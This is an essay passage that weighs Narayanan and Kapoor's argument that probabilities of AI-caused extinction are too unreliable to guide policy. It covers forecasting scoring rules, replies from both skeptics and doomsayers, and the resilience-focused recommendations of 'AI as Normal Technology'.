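Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three possible sources for such a number. The first is past cases, which insurers use to estimate the risk of a car crash, but there are none of extinction by AI. The second is a theory from which the risk can be calculated, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has one for AI. The third is personal judgment, which they regard as a feeling expressed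 as a number.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it doesn't happen. The usual scoring rule squares the error, so the first forecaster's penalty is only about 0.0001 points larger. On an everyday question, saying 60 percent instead of 70 about something that happens adds 0.07 points to the penalty, about 700 times as much. People can therefore earn excellent scores while being wrong about rare disasters by a factor of a hundred.

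The objection is strong, but it applies to low estimates as much as high ones. A skeptic who puts the risk near zero has no better basis for that figure than a doomsayer has for 20 percent. Like the first-cause reply, the objection also assumes that the past contains no comparable cases. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology, because earlier technologies would then be comparable cases, and none of them caused extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI may spread like electricity even if the history of electricity can't be used to estimate the chance of an extinction.

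*AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments pursue research to reduce the uncertainty, and *resilience*, meaning measures that limit the damage whatever its cause. Better defences against hacking, for example, would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. The paper rejects drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI would be hard to control, because they would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A doomsayer can answer that resilience won't help much against a machine that people can't stop. Whether to go further, for example by halting the development of more powerful models, depends on how likely such a machine is, so governments have to guess at that likelihood even if they refuse to put a number on it.
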